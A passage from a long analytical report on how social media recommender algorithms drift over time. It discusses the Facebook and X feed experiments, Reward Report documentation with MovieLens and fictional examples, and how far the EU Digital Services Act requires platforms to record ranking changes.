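A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. Suppose 10% of posts in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, compared with 5.9% in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown 5.9/0.76 = 7.8%, only 22% less than the chronological feed. But the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and only 51 of its 91 days fell on or after election day. If the reduction applied only to those days, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 6.8%, or 32% less.

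On these assumptions, the emergency changes account for between a fifth and a half of the gap, and the ordinary algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. But the assumptions treat the two studies as more comparable than they are. Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with two or more reports against it, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated outlets. The changes could also have reduced untrustworthy content in the chronological group's feeds, if its members' friends had fewer dubious posts to reshare.

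Another paper from the same Meta partnership supports the view that 2020 was an unusual time. González-Bailón and colleagues traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They used public reports to date the strictest moderation to two periods, 9 October to 10 December 2020 and January 2021. More than two thirds of the feed experiment fell in the first.

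The analysis covered chains of at least 100 reshares. The average misinformation chain had 770 reshares before 9 October and 495 in the first strict period, a fall of 36%. When moderation eased in December, the average rose to 572. The average for all chains of at least 100 reshares fell by only 2% at the first change and kept falling at the second, so a general change in how much people reshared does not easily explain the pattern.

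The timing doesn't fully match, however. Views of large misinformation chains had been falling since July and were already close to zero just before the election. González-Bailón and colleagues think that moderation probably intensified gradually as the election approached, but say their data suggest important changes that Facebook never documented. The academic members of the team, who were Meta's research partners, asked the company for more details of the emergency measures and did not get them.

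The original researchers replied that they stood by their process and results. According to Jackson, they also said they had warned readers that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Bagchi and colleagues did not think this was enough, because the ranking system had changed during the experiment and readers had no way of knowing.

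*Science*, which had published the study, printed the letter with an editorial by its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editorial said that Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether the partnership was independent. Michael Wagner, the professor whom the project appointed to observe it, said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that companies have too much power over access to data but strongly reject the claim that Meta controlled how the team coded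 its variables.

Bagchi and colleagues seem right that the finding on exposure describes Facebook's algorithm in late 2020, so the 40.9% figure doesn't necessarily describe the algorithm in an ordinary year. The implications for the finding on attitudes are less clear. With the ordinary algorithm, the two feeds would probably have differed less in untrustworthy news, so the experiment is less likely to have missed a large effect through that route. But the chronological feed had only about half as much uncivil content as the algorithmic feed, even though Meta was demoting hate speech in the algorithmic feed at the time. In an ordinary year that difference might have been larger, and any effect on hostility might have been larger too.

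To work out which of these matters more, people outside Meta need a list of the changes, showing when each began and ended and which groups of users it reached. Facebook evidently had such a list, since the congressional committee received it. Guess and colleagues preregistered their plans, but that could not protect their study from changes the company did not publicly record.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

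The Facebook experiment had another limitation, which no log of changes would have fixed. Its participants had used the algorithmic feed for years before the researchers took it away. If the algorithm had already changed their views, or led them to accounts they kept following, three months without it might not undo those effects.

Gauthier and colleagues could study both directions because X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

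Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all these attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

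Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed the same index by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other group, so a small sample can't explain this result. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation.

Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded their exposure by saving the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, a much larger difference.

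Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who never switched. Users who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts, so the algorithm still affected what they saw.

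This mechanism is convincing, but the experiment showed only part of it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence of the effect is an inference from the accounts people followed. Differences between participants could also explain the result. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the result, but it can't remove differences in personality. Someone who goes to the trouble of avoiding an algorithm may also react to it differently.

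The results apply to one platform under one owner in one summer. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during the study without their noticing, as happened to the Facebook team. Still, the study considerably weakens the argument that, because turning a feed off had no effect, feeds don't affect politics.

Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X that did change affective polarisation, or how people felt about the other side. It used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in the algorithmic feed. One possible reason for the different result is that the extension targeted hostile posts, whereas switching feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment.

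These results suggest that reversing a change to a recommender may not reverse its effects. If a ranker promotes one kind of account for two years, people will have followed many of those accounts by the time the company restores the old weights. The log would show the old formula, but the feeds would still differ from the ones that formula used to produce.

### Wellbeing

Experiments on ranking provide weaker support for claims about anxiety and unhappiness than for claims about politics. The X experiment is among the best recent evidence, because participants received randomly assigned feeds and reported their life satisfaction before and after. It found no significant effect in either direction.

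Moving to the algorithm lowered wellbeing by an estimated 0.033 standard deviations (p = 0.344), which implies a 95% interval from an improvement of about 0.04 to a worsening of about 0.10. This uncertainty matters because the upper end is nearly as large as the effect on political attitudes, which the same study treats as important. The opposite switch gives a narrower interval, from about −0.03 to 0.05, but by the study's own reasoning, removing an algorithm isn't a good test of the effects it has already had.

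The participants were also adults who volunteered for surveys and used X at least several times a month. The results may not transfer to teenagers or video apps, which are the focus of much of the public worry about wellbeing. Everyone in the study stayed on X, so it compared two ways of ordering posts and did not test whether people would be happier using the service less.

Evidence on behaviour can be mistaken for evidence on wellbeing. The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied increased late-night use of a video app. Recommenders could plausibly harm people by reducing their sleep, but the experiment measured time in the app, not sleep, and some of those viewers may have been awake anyway. The survey of Facebook users with and without ads has the opposite problem, because the price at which someone would give up a service may reflect habit and fear of missing out as well as satisfaction.

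An operator that suspects harm should add questions about sleep and mood to its regular surveys of the holdout and main groups, and link each person's answers to what they saw.

### Effects that take years or reach everyone

Suppose a feed shifts people's attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month. If the shifts accumulate fully, the total is 0.03 after three months and 0.6 after five years, which would be a very large effect. But people also forget and hear other views. If they keep only 80% of the accumulated shift from one month to the next, the total is 0.024 after three months and never exceeds 0.05.

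An experiment with 10,000 people in each group can't reliably detect an effect of either 0.03 or 0.024, let alone tell them apart, so it can't reliably distinguish a feed that transforms opinion within five years from one that hardly matters. Iyer reports that one explanation the Facebook researchers offered for their null result was that three months was too short. In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen similarly suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

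Longer experiments would help, but they get harder to interpret each month. Participants leave, news events intervene, and the company keeps changing the algorithm in the control group. Networks of friends and followed accounts also build up slowly, and the chronological feed in the Facebook studies left them in place. Messing, commenting on those studies, cautions that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise these networks even if the ranking of posts has little effect.

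An experiment on a small share of users, however long it runs, also misses the effects that users' feeds have on other people. Suppose an angrier feed raises a user's hostility by 0.02 standard deviations, and being surrounded by people with angrier feeds raises it by another 0.10. If researchers give a calmer feed to 10,000 people in a country of 200 million users, those 10,000 still have the same angry friends, colleagues and politicians as the control group. The experiment would measure a drop in hostility of only 0.02 standard deviations, while changing the feed for the whole country would lower it by 0.12.

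A small experiment can also overstate the effect of a full launch. A party might gain votes among the few users whose feeds favour its style of posting, but once everyone has such a feed, its rivals can copy the style and cancel the advantage. Either way, newspapers and parties respond to what the whole audience sees, so an experiment on a few thousand people leaves out most of the effect on institutions.

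González-Bailón and colleagues doubt that anyone could run a randomised trial of a whole platform's emergency measures, particularly since Facebook introduced them in response to events. Researchers instead have to reason about what would have happened without the measures. For instance, they would normally expect political misinformation to increase before an election, so a fall to almost nothing strongly suggests that moderation worked.

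Ordinary launches give researchers better opportunities to study social effects than emergencies do. If a company introduces a new ranker in some regions three months before others, and picks the order at random, researchers can compare whole communities, including their local newspapers and politicians. Friendships and news still cross regional borders, and three months is a short time. But a company that already launches in stages would lose little by randomising the order, and anyone who knew which region got which version on which date could still make the comparison years later.

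## Writing a record that is kept up to date

Before a new ranker launches, it is best to record which regions will get it first and what the team expects to happen. Engineers change jobs, and those who stay may later misremember the outcome as what they expected.

The Reward Report is a template for such a record, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* sets out its questions in full. The report keeps the team's predictions and the results in one document. Its questions also apply to feeds that are retrained repeatedly but don't use reinforcement learning.

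### The six sections

Gilbert and colleagues divide the report as follows:

- System details: who runs the system, who wrote the report, how to reach them, and the dates between which this reward function applies.
- Optimisation intent: the goal, the planning horizon, the metrics in the reward, the metrics used only for tuning, the oversight metrics, and any known cases in which similar systems exploited their reward.
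- Institutional interface: whose job the system takes over, who else it affects, what explanations it gives, and how people can contest its decisions.
- Implementation: how the team scaled the terms of the reward, how it measures them, which algorithm it uses, where the training data comes from, and which small engineering choices have a surprisingly large effect.
- Evaluation: how the team tested the system before launch, how far those tests predict its behaviour in use, what standards it must meet, and what has surprised the team since.
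- System maintenance: how often the team revisits the report, which events force an earlier revision, and a changelog.

Ordinary engineering notes rarely cover several of these questions, such as what the team gains by learning from data instead of using a fixed model or a hand-written rule, and which outside changes the system takes into account and which it leaves out. For a typical video feed, the answer to the second would be that the ranking model reacts to what viewers do but has no term for what creators decide to make.

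### Good and evasive answers

In a good entry for oversight metrics, the team names a quantity, explains how they measure it, and gives their reasons for watching it and for keeping it out of the reward. An entry like "We monitor the health of our community" is too vague to test. The published report on MovieLens, the film recommendation site, lists its numbers of users, films and ratings, its monthly active users, and each user's logins. These are easy to count, but all could rise while the recommendations got narrower.

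The data flow section of the template covers how often each component retrains and why, whether the sample is biased, and whether the team discards or reweights data. A statement like "We use interactions to improve your experience" gives none of this information. The MovieLens report is much better because it explains that people rate only films that appear on a page and that they have watched, and that the site influences both what appears and what people watch. It also explains that the stored time is when someone entered a rating, not when they watched the film, which makes the effect of a recommendation harder to detect.

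"Regularly" is too vague to commit anyone to a reporting interval. The MovieLens team would revisit its report after each major update to the interface or the underlying software, but a feed can also drift between those updates. With a fixed interval, somebody looks at the figures even when nobody thinks anything has changed.

An update trigger needs a numerical threshold, a place to look up the current value, and a person who has to respond by a deadline. The MovieLens report instead refers to a "large change" in oversight metrics or to "many" dissatisfied users on a forum. The threshold has to account for the sample size. Suppose a video service sets its trigger at 5% distressing content and the true rate is 4.0%. With a monthly sample of 1,000 independent recommendations, chance alone would set off the trigger about once in 20 months. With 10,000, it would almost never do so.

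Lambert and colleagues call the ability to evolve over time the most important feature of a Reward Report, and say that the changelog shows this best. A good changelog entry lists the change, the expected and observed results, and the person who made the decision, whereas an entry such as "Various improvements to relevance" is evasive. Gilbert and colleagues recommend writing down expectations for each scheduled change so that researchers can later judge how well the designers understood their own system.

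Their report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, has gaps because the researchers had little to write down. They compiled it from public documents and correspondence with the designers. The entry on measurement is blank. Under data flow, they wrote that Meta planned to retrain the model but had not specified when or on what data. Under update triggers, they could only guess that a public scandal might prompt a revision. These gaps are useful because readers can see from them what to ask Meta.

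A company that fills in its own report may be tempted to cover such gaps with general statements. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) cites a review of the public part of a filing by Weibo, the Chinese social network, on its "hot search" ranking. The reviewers, Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the filing contained. An auditor can apply the same test to any entry in a Reward Report.

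### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Several older formats record some of the same information. According to *Policy Cards* (2025), a model card describes a trained model's intended use, evaluation data, performance and known limitations, and a system card summarises the risks, safeguards and performance of a whole deployed system. A datasheet documents a dataset, including its collection method and the people it represents.

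Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new model card for each version of a system would not be enough to hold anyone accountable. They give three reasons. The effects of successive updates build on each other. Model cards don't record why the designers chose to use machine learning, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. And a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

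Suppose the imaginary video service, whose share of distressing recommendations rose from 4.0% in 2024 to 7.0% in 2026, had published a model card every quarter. The cards might show that the ranking model predicted viewing time equally well throughout, for every age group. They would not show that an engineer had increased the weight on viewing time, because that weight is in a separate formula that combines the model's predictions. They would also omit the growing supply of distressing videos and the team's original expectation that the share would stay near 4%.

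BlenderBot 3 combines several models and safety filters. Mehta and colleagues similarly argue that a separate card for each classifier would explain little about the chatbot, because each part's performance depends on the others. A feed with a candidate generator, a ranking model and re-ranking rules has the same problem.

The claim therefore holds for model cards as people usually write them. It is less convincing as a claim about the format, because a team could add expectations, triggers and a changelog to a model card or, better, to a system card, which would make it equivalent to a Reward Report.

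Mehta and colleagues, who include the lead author of the Reward Reports paper, concede that Reward Reports fall short of tracking performance on key metrics over time. A model card at least gives detailed measurements for one date. The safest choice is to attach a table of measurements to every revision of the Reward Report.

A documentation format helps only if someone keeps the record up to date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) observes that major changes to AI models rarely lead to matching changes in their documentation. Without those updates, there is no series of cards to compare with a Reward Report.

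### MovieLens

The MovieLens report has 13 changelog entries, which run from the site's release in August 1997 to March 2015. Gilbert and colleagues based it on a published history of the project. It gives the reward for recommending a film as

0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(popularity)

Popularity is the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days. Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest.

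Suppose film A has a rating rank of 0.95 and a popularity rank of 0.30, and film B has 0.90 for both. A scores 0.885 and B scores 0.90, so B comes first. Before version 4.0, in November 2014, the order depended only on the predicted rating, so A would have come first.

The section on performance metrics mentions this change, but the changelog does not. Its entry for version 4.0 covers the new interface, the choice of recommender, the removal of a legend and a new source of film posters. Someone investigating why popular films had become more prominent after 2014 would probably start with the changelog and find no explanation. Requiring a changelog entry for every edit to the reward section would have prevented this.

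The popularity term also creates a small feedback loop, because a film near the top of many lists is likely to collect more ratings, which raises its popularity for the next ten days. The report lists new films, users who join or leave, and shifting tastes as sources of change. According to the report, these changes are more likely to come from outside than from MovieLens, and the site's data is too coarse to detect such feedback.

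Yet the 2014 filter bubble study had already found that the site's recommendations became slightly more alike over time. This finding belongs under "unexpected behaviour" in the report, whatever its cause, but that section states that there was no such behaviour.

### The traffic controller

The other example is fictional, although it builds on a real traffic simulator. A controller trained by reinforcement learning sends advice on lanes and speed to self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California. Its reward favours avoiding collisions, keeping traffic close to 25 metres per second and leaving at least one second between vehicles. The state transport department, Caltrans, runs it and meets the public works departments of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. The changelog has six entries:

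- 8 October 2020: first report, based only on simulation.
- 1 January 2021: the controller goes live, and the agencies agree on the six-week interval.
- 14 February: the controller does worse than the simulation predicted, so the team lengthens the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrains it.
- 1 April: Caltrans reports that the controller behaves oddly around diesel vehicles. The agencies add diesel traffic and congestion to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone, since accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased.
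- 15 May: the agencies note that diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly. They change nothing.
- 12 June: residents complain about noisy diesel vehicles on nearby streets. Officials consult the changelog, conclude that the controller has been discouraging diesel vehicles from using the exit, and set up a task force.

The record let officials connect complaints in one neighbourhood with an anomaly Caltrans had noticed at the freeway exit 72 days earlier. Without the record, they might have blamed a navigation app or a new warehouse.

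But it didn't prevent the harm. In May, a number that officials had chosen to watch was falling, but the report let the agencies decide whether a shift was significant. The metrics may also have misled them, because the report treats less congestion at the exit as an improvement. A trigger such as "diesel traffic falls by 10%" would have forced them to ask where the vehicles had gone. Residents' complaints weren't on the list of triggers either.

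The report also contradicts itself about when the diesel problem was first recorded. Its section on failure modes gives version 0.3, in February, but the changelog gives version 0.4, in April. If a fictional record with six entries contains such a mistake, a real one with hundreds will need somebody to check it. Gilbert and colleagues invented the story, so it illustrates how they hope a changelog will work but is not evidence that it does.

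### A report for the imaginary video service

A short Reward Report for the video service, as of April 2026, might read:

- System details: main feed, all countries. The feed team runs the system and writes this report. Current weights apply from 10 March 2026.
- Optimisation intent: raise viewing time, likes and shares, one step ahead. The team also picks winning variants by viewing time in two-week tests. Oversight metric: the distressing share of 10,000 random recommendations a month. It is not in the reward because the classifier misses one distressing video in ten, and training on it would favour the videos it misses. Known failure: people watch shocking videos to the end and then regret it.
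- Institutional interface: the feed affects viewers, creators, news publishers and moderators. Viewers can hide a topic. The safety team can demand a review at any time.
- Implementation: viewing time has a weight of 1.0 in half of the regions and 1.5 in the rest. A like counts 1 and a share 2. The model retrains every night on the last 30 days, and 95% of that data comes from the feed's own recommendations. The system does not model what creators choose to make.
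- Evaluation: two-week tests, a random 1% holdout on the 2024 model, and a yearly replay of archived models. Two-week tests are too small to detect most changes in distressing content.
- System maintenance: review every March, June, September and December. If a monthly sample exceeds 5% distressing content, the head of feed must add an entry within 14 days.

| Date | What changed | Expected | Observed | Who decided |
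|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | First report. The holdout begins. | Distressing share stays between 3.5% and 4.5% | December 2024: 4.0% | Head of feed |
| 4 February 2025 | Viewing-time weight goes from 1.0 to 1.5 | Viewing time up 0.5%; distressing share at most 4.5% | June 2025: viewing time up 0.6%; share 4.7%, holdout 4.2% | Product director, against the safety team's advice |
| 5 August 2025 | July's sample reaches 5.2% and sets off the trigger. No change to ranking. | War coverage explains the rise; share falls below 5% by December | December 2025: 5.9%, holdout 4.4% | Head of feed |
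| 10 March 2026 | Share reaches 7.0%, holdout 4.6%. Weight returns to 1.0 in half of the regions, chosen at random. | Share falls to 6.0% in those regions within a month | April 2026: 6.2% there, 7.0% elsewhere | Product director and head of safety |

The team fills in the "observed" column later and never edits the "expected" one. By June 2025, two months before the trigger went off, the team could see that the distressing share was 0.2 points higher than predicted. That difference is within the sampling error of one month's sample, so it wasn't conclusive, but it was a reason to look again at the safety team's advice.

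The team could test the guess in the August entry against the holdout. Holdout users were living through the same war, but their share had risen by only 0.4 points since 2024, compared with 1.9 points for everyone else. War coverage was therefore a poor explanation on its own, although the newer models might have promoted it more than the old one did. The team had these figures at the December review but took no action until March. It could avoid such a delay by making a failed prediction enough to trigger action.

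The team used a replay to guide the last entry. It showed that the whole 2024 model would have recommended 5.5% distressing content to the users of 2026, so restoring a single weight would probably reduce distressing content by less than restoring the whole model. Because the regions were chosen at random, the team can attribute most of the difference between 6.2% and 7.0% to the weight.

### Cost and the number of changes

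Companies can reasonably object that this work takes time. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, finds that people still produce most AI documentation by hand. For the video service, the writing might take a few days each quarter. Human raters also have to check the classifier, which takes about eight hours a month for 1,000 videos at 30 seconds each. The holdout is probably the biggest drawback, since its users miss out on two years of improvements.

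Automation may reduce how much people have to write. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a pilot at Amazon in which AI agents maintained the documentation of a service for analysing experiments. Over 43 days, the agents handled 499 support tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation. They drafted each correction in under five minutes, and a person reviewed every draft. In 35 cases, the agent answered the same ticket again after the documentation was corrected, and AI judges preferred the new answer 71% of the time.

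These results are of limited help for tracking drift, because more than 90% of the gaps were missing topics rather than outdated ones. The agent that checked documentation against new code, which a recommender team would need most, found nothing during the pilot. Masoero didn't measure how long the reviewers took, so the pilot doesn't show whether the system saved work overall.

A related objection is that a large platform makes thousands of small changes a year, too many for anyone to write a thoughtful entry for each. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes automated testing of changes to industrial recommenders, gives some idea of the volume. It reports scores for 810 variants in one feed and 773 in another, and the system kept about 4% of tested variants in the first and 5% in the second.

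However, the same paper also gives a good reason to record the selection rule. The researchers had an incomplete history of the thresholds for keeping a variant, so they applied a single reference threshold to all the results afterwards. In one configuration, a variant could join the base for later tests after one good run, with no second run to confirm it, so some of those variants may have done well by chance.

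A team can keep up with the volume of changes if software logs each accepted variant and people write one entry per quarter, giving the metric, the threshold, the length of the tests, and the number of variants tried and kept. Changes to the reward, the horizon, the training data or the exploration are worth recording in separate entries.

The quarterly entry should also compare the whole batch of launches with the holdout, because the launch that sets off the 5% trigger may have added almost nothing to the rise.

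### Secrecy, gaming and self-reporting

Companies may regard weights and training data as trade secrets, which justifies limiting who can read the report but not leaving it unwritten. The video service could show the full version to an auditor and publish a shorter one with dates, oversight metrics and the direction of each change. An entry such as "We gave viewing time more weight on 4 February 2025" would help outside researchers but be of little use to a competitor. The auditor should read both versions, because the public one can easily become as uninformative as the public part of Weibo's filing.

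Creators could also use a published formula to game the ranking. MovieLens can publish its exact reward with little risk of this because, according to its Reward Report, the site is too small to have much influence on film studios. A large platform can't assume its influence is so small. If it announced that a share counts twice as much as a like, many creators would start asking viewers to share.

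Creators already work out much by trial and error, though, and large studios can run more trials than beginners. Publishing the weights three months late would make them less useful for gaming the system and would barely affect the study of drift over years. Details of the classifier need more protection. A creator who knew exactly what it labels as distressing could edit a video to avoid the label, and the measured share would fall while the feed stayed just as distressing. The monthly check by human raters would help reveal this.

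The hardest objection to answer is that companies write these reports about themselves. Mehta and colleagues compare AI documentation with the environmental impact statements required by a 1970 US law. In their account, the statements became justifications for projects instead of a way to hold agencies accountable for the effects. A company could misuse a Reward Report in the same way, by choosing flattering oversight metrics or writing down its expectations after seeing the results. Its lawyers may also prefer vague entries, because candid ones could be used as evidence in court.

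Time-stamped entries are harder to backdate, and naming the decision-maker gives that person a reason to care whether an entry is accurate. Neither measure stops a company from leaving something out. The format helps mainly because specific statements are riskier to falsify. A leaked spreadsheet or an outside audit could contradict "4.7% in June 2025", but not a vague statement like "we take distressing content seriously".

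### Adoption and later proposals

No large platform appears to have publicly adopted the Reward Report. The website where Gilbert and colleagues offer the template and a guide for contributors doesn't list one. MovieLens belongs to a university research group, and Gilbert and colleagues, not Meta, wrote the report on Meta's chatbot. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches the format, but this is weak evidence of independent interest because Nathan Lambert, one of the format's inventors, worked there when the 2023 paper appeared. A company could be using the template privately.

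Later proposals mostly add automation and clearer standards for what to disclose. *Silent Updates* (2026) includes a scorecard for companies that offer AI models to developers. The criteria are whether a developer can keep using an exact version, whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour as well as new releases, whether it covers safety filters, and whether the company notifies developers. Users of a feed generally can't keep last year's version, so they depend more on the changelog.

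*TechOps* (2025) offers documentation templates for the EU's AI Act, with a section on monitoring a system and tracking its versions throughout its life. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that software generate a system card automatically for each release. The software would check the card's format, sign it cryptographically and give it the release's version number. Readers could compare two cards line by line, and the company could search all its cards for outdated entries.

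For the video service, this would capture weights, refit dates and classifier versions automatically. The nightly retraining changes the feed without a software release, so the service would have to generate a card for each refit as well. People would still have to supply the expectations and the reasons. A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since it was signed, but the entry may have been wrong from the start.

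*Policy Cards* proposes a machine-readable list of the rules that a deployed AI system must follow and the evidence it must produce. The proposal is about AI agents, but a feed's update triggers could take the same form. If a monthly sample exceeded 5%, software could block further ranking launches until the head of feed added an entry. The August 2025 entry would have satisfied that rule even if the ranking stayed the same, so the rule should also require approval from someone outside the feed team.

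Mehta and colleagues want reports to draw on users' complaints too. They suggest sorting complaints into standard categories, much as HELM, a set of tests for language models, scores every model on the same measures. The number of complaints could be a problem, since a single environmental impact statement in 2020 received about 59,000 comments. A feed's operator would mostly need monthly counts for each category, plus a random sample to read. If complaints about distressing videos had doubled in the spring of 2025, the video service would have had a warning independent of its classifier, months before the 5% trigger went off.

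## What the law requires platforms to record

Companies write Reward Reports voluntarily, if at all, but the EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires platforms operating in the EU to record some of the same information. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large". These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

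None of the duties is specifically about drift, so we can test each one on the imaginary video service. Its share of distressing recommendations rose from 4.0% in 2024 to 7.0% in 2026, and no single launch explains most of that rise.

### Ranking parameters

Article 27 applies to online platforms that use recommender systems, not only to very large ones. Their terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the "main parameters" of those systems and any options users have to change them. This explanation must include the most significant criteria for suggesting an item and the reasons for their relative importance.

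The video service could probably comply with two sentences: "We mainly show you videos that we expect you to watch for a long time, because viewing time is a good sign of interest. We also consider whether you are likely to like or share them." The wording could stay the same from 2024 to 2026 even though the team raised the weight on viewing time from 1.0 to 1.5, because the change made an already important criterion more important. Article 27 doesn't require the weights, the dates of changes or copies of earlier versions.

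It is also unclear whether the criteria include the metrics a team uses to pick winning experiments. A lawyer could reasonably argue that these aren't parameters of the recommender.

Article 27 would therefore miss almost all slow drift. Researchers can still learn roughly when a company announced a new signal or dropped an old one by saving each platform's terms every month.

### Yearly risk assessments

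Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They do this at least once a year. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

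The platform has to consider how the design of its recommender influences each risk. This duty covers slow drift, because the article applies to actual and foreseeable harm whether or not a launch caused it. But the article doesn't prescribe any measurement or require a comparison with the previous year.

Suppose the video service rates its risk as "medium" whenever the distressing share is between 3% and 8%. It would then report a medium risk in 2024, 2025 and 2026, even if the share rose by three quarters over those years. If it published the share itself, measured the same way each year, readers would clearly see the rise by the second report.

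Yearly assessments can also hide drift if the baseline resets each year. If each assessment only flags a rise of more than one percentage point since the last one, a feed that gets worse by 0.8 points a year will pass every time and be four points worse after five years. Each assessment should therefore compare the current year with the first year on record as well as with the previous year.

### Assessments before a launch

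Platforms must also assess risks before they deploy "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. This rule is sensible for a new chatbot or a new kind of feed but poorly suited to drift. A nightly refit is hardly a new functionality, and dozens of small launches can together raise a risk substantially without any of them being critical.

The rule also depends on the company's own forecast. Before the weight change of February 2025, the video service's product director expected the distressing share to reach 4.5% at most. Someone who expects so small a change will see no need for a special assessment, so people who underestimate a risk are also less likely to assess it. A cumulative trigger would work better, such as requiring the company to reassess whenever the share has moved by a full percentage point since the last assessment, whatever the cause.

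X has become the main test of the existing rule. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. The European Commission opened an investigation, partly into whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions, according to its notice *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

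Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that the Commission should make clear that platforms can't choose to leave out integrated services. The investigation is still open. But if a company can omit a launch as visible as Grok's from three reports in a row, the same rule seems unlikely to reveal many changes to weights.

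### Supporting documents

Platforms must keep the supporting documents of each risk assessment for at least three years, and hand them over if the Commission or the national regulator asks. Three years is short for tracking changes in a recommender system, which can take five years. An investigator in December 2026 who wanted to know how a feed behaved in mid-2023 could find that the company had lawfully deleted the documents a few months earlier.

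The duty covers documents that support the assessment. It doesn't obviously cover archived models, old weights or the results of a holdout, unless the company relied on them. A company that has never measured distressing content has no records of it to keep. This creates a slightly perverse incentive not to measure harms, because measuring one produces evidence that a regulator can later request and leaves the team with more to explain.

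Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish a searchable archive of the ads they show. Each entry includes the content, who paid, the dates the ad ran, the main targeting parameters and the number of people reached, and it stays available until a year after the ad last appeared. The DSA requires no similar archive for ordinary recommendations. A complete one would be enormous and could reveal what individuals watch, but a weekly list of the thousand most recommended videos in each country would avoid both problems and show how the most popular content changes.

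Beyond the standing documents, Article 40 requires a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender when regulators ask. It also gives approved researchers a route to data. The regulators' power may be the most useful one for investigating drift, since "testing" should include experiments. However, an explanation in 2026 of a decision from 2022 can only be as good as the notes made at the time.

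During a serious threat to public security or public health, Article 36 lets the Commission require a platform to take emergency measures for up to three months, which can be extended by up to three more. The platform must then report what it did and what effect it had, with figures, and the Commission must publish its decision. Article 36 does not cover changes that a platform makes on its own initiative, such as Meta's 63 "break-glass" changes in 2020. Similar records of those changes would have helped the researchers whose Facebook experiment overlapped with them.

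### Mitigation and the feed without profiling

Once a platform has identified a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The article's examples include testing and adapting the recommender and improving internal documentation, but a company can choose other measures.

The word "effective" matters most for drift. To show that a measure works, a company must compare the feed before and after introducing it, and must repeat the comparison to show that it still works. Suppose the video service introduces a filter that removes half of the distressing videos, cutting their share of the feed from 6% to 3%, and the supply of such videos then doubles. The filter still removes half of them, but their share is back at 6%, and a record stating only that the service has a filter would still be accurate without revealing the increase.

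Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This gives users a right and does not require platforms to document anything, but an auditor could save both versions of a feed at fixed intervals to help measure drift. If distressing videos rose from 4% to 7% of the personalised feed and stayed at 3% of the other one, a growing supply of such videos would be a less likely explanation for the rise.

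Comparing the personalised feed with the alternative feed has limits. The DSA doesn't specify how the alternative feed must rank items, so a company could rank by date, by popularity in the country, or by some other rule, and could change the rule later. A popularity ranking would also reflect whatever the personalised feed had made popular. And the people who choose the alternative differ from those who don't, so their behaviour can't replace data from a randomly chosen holdout group.

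### The findings against TikTok

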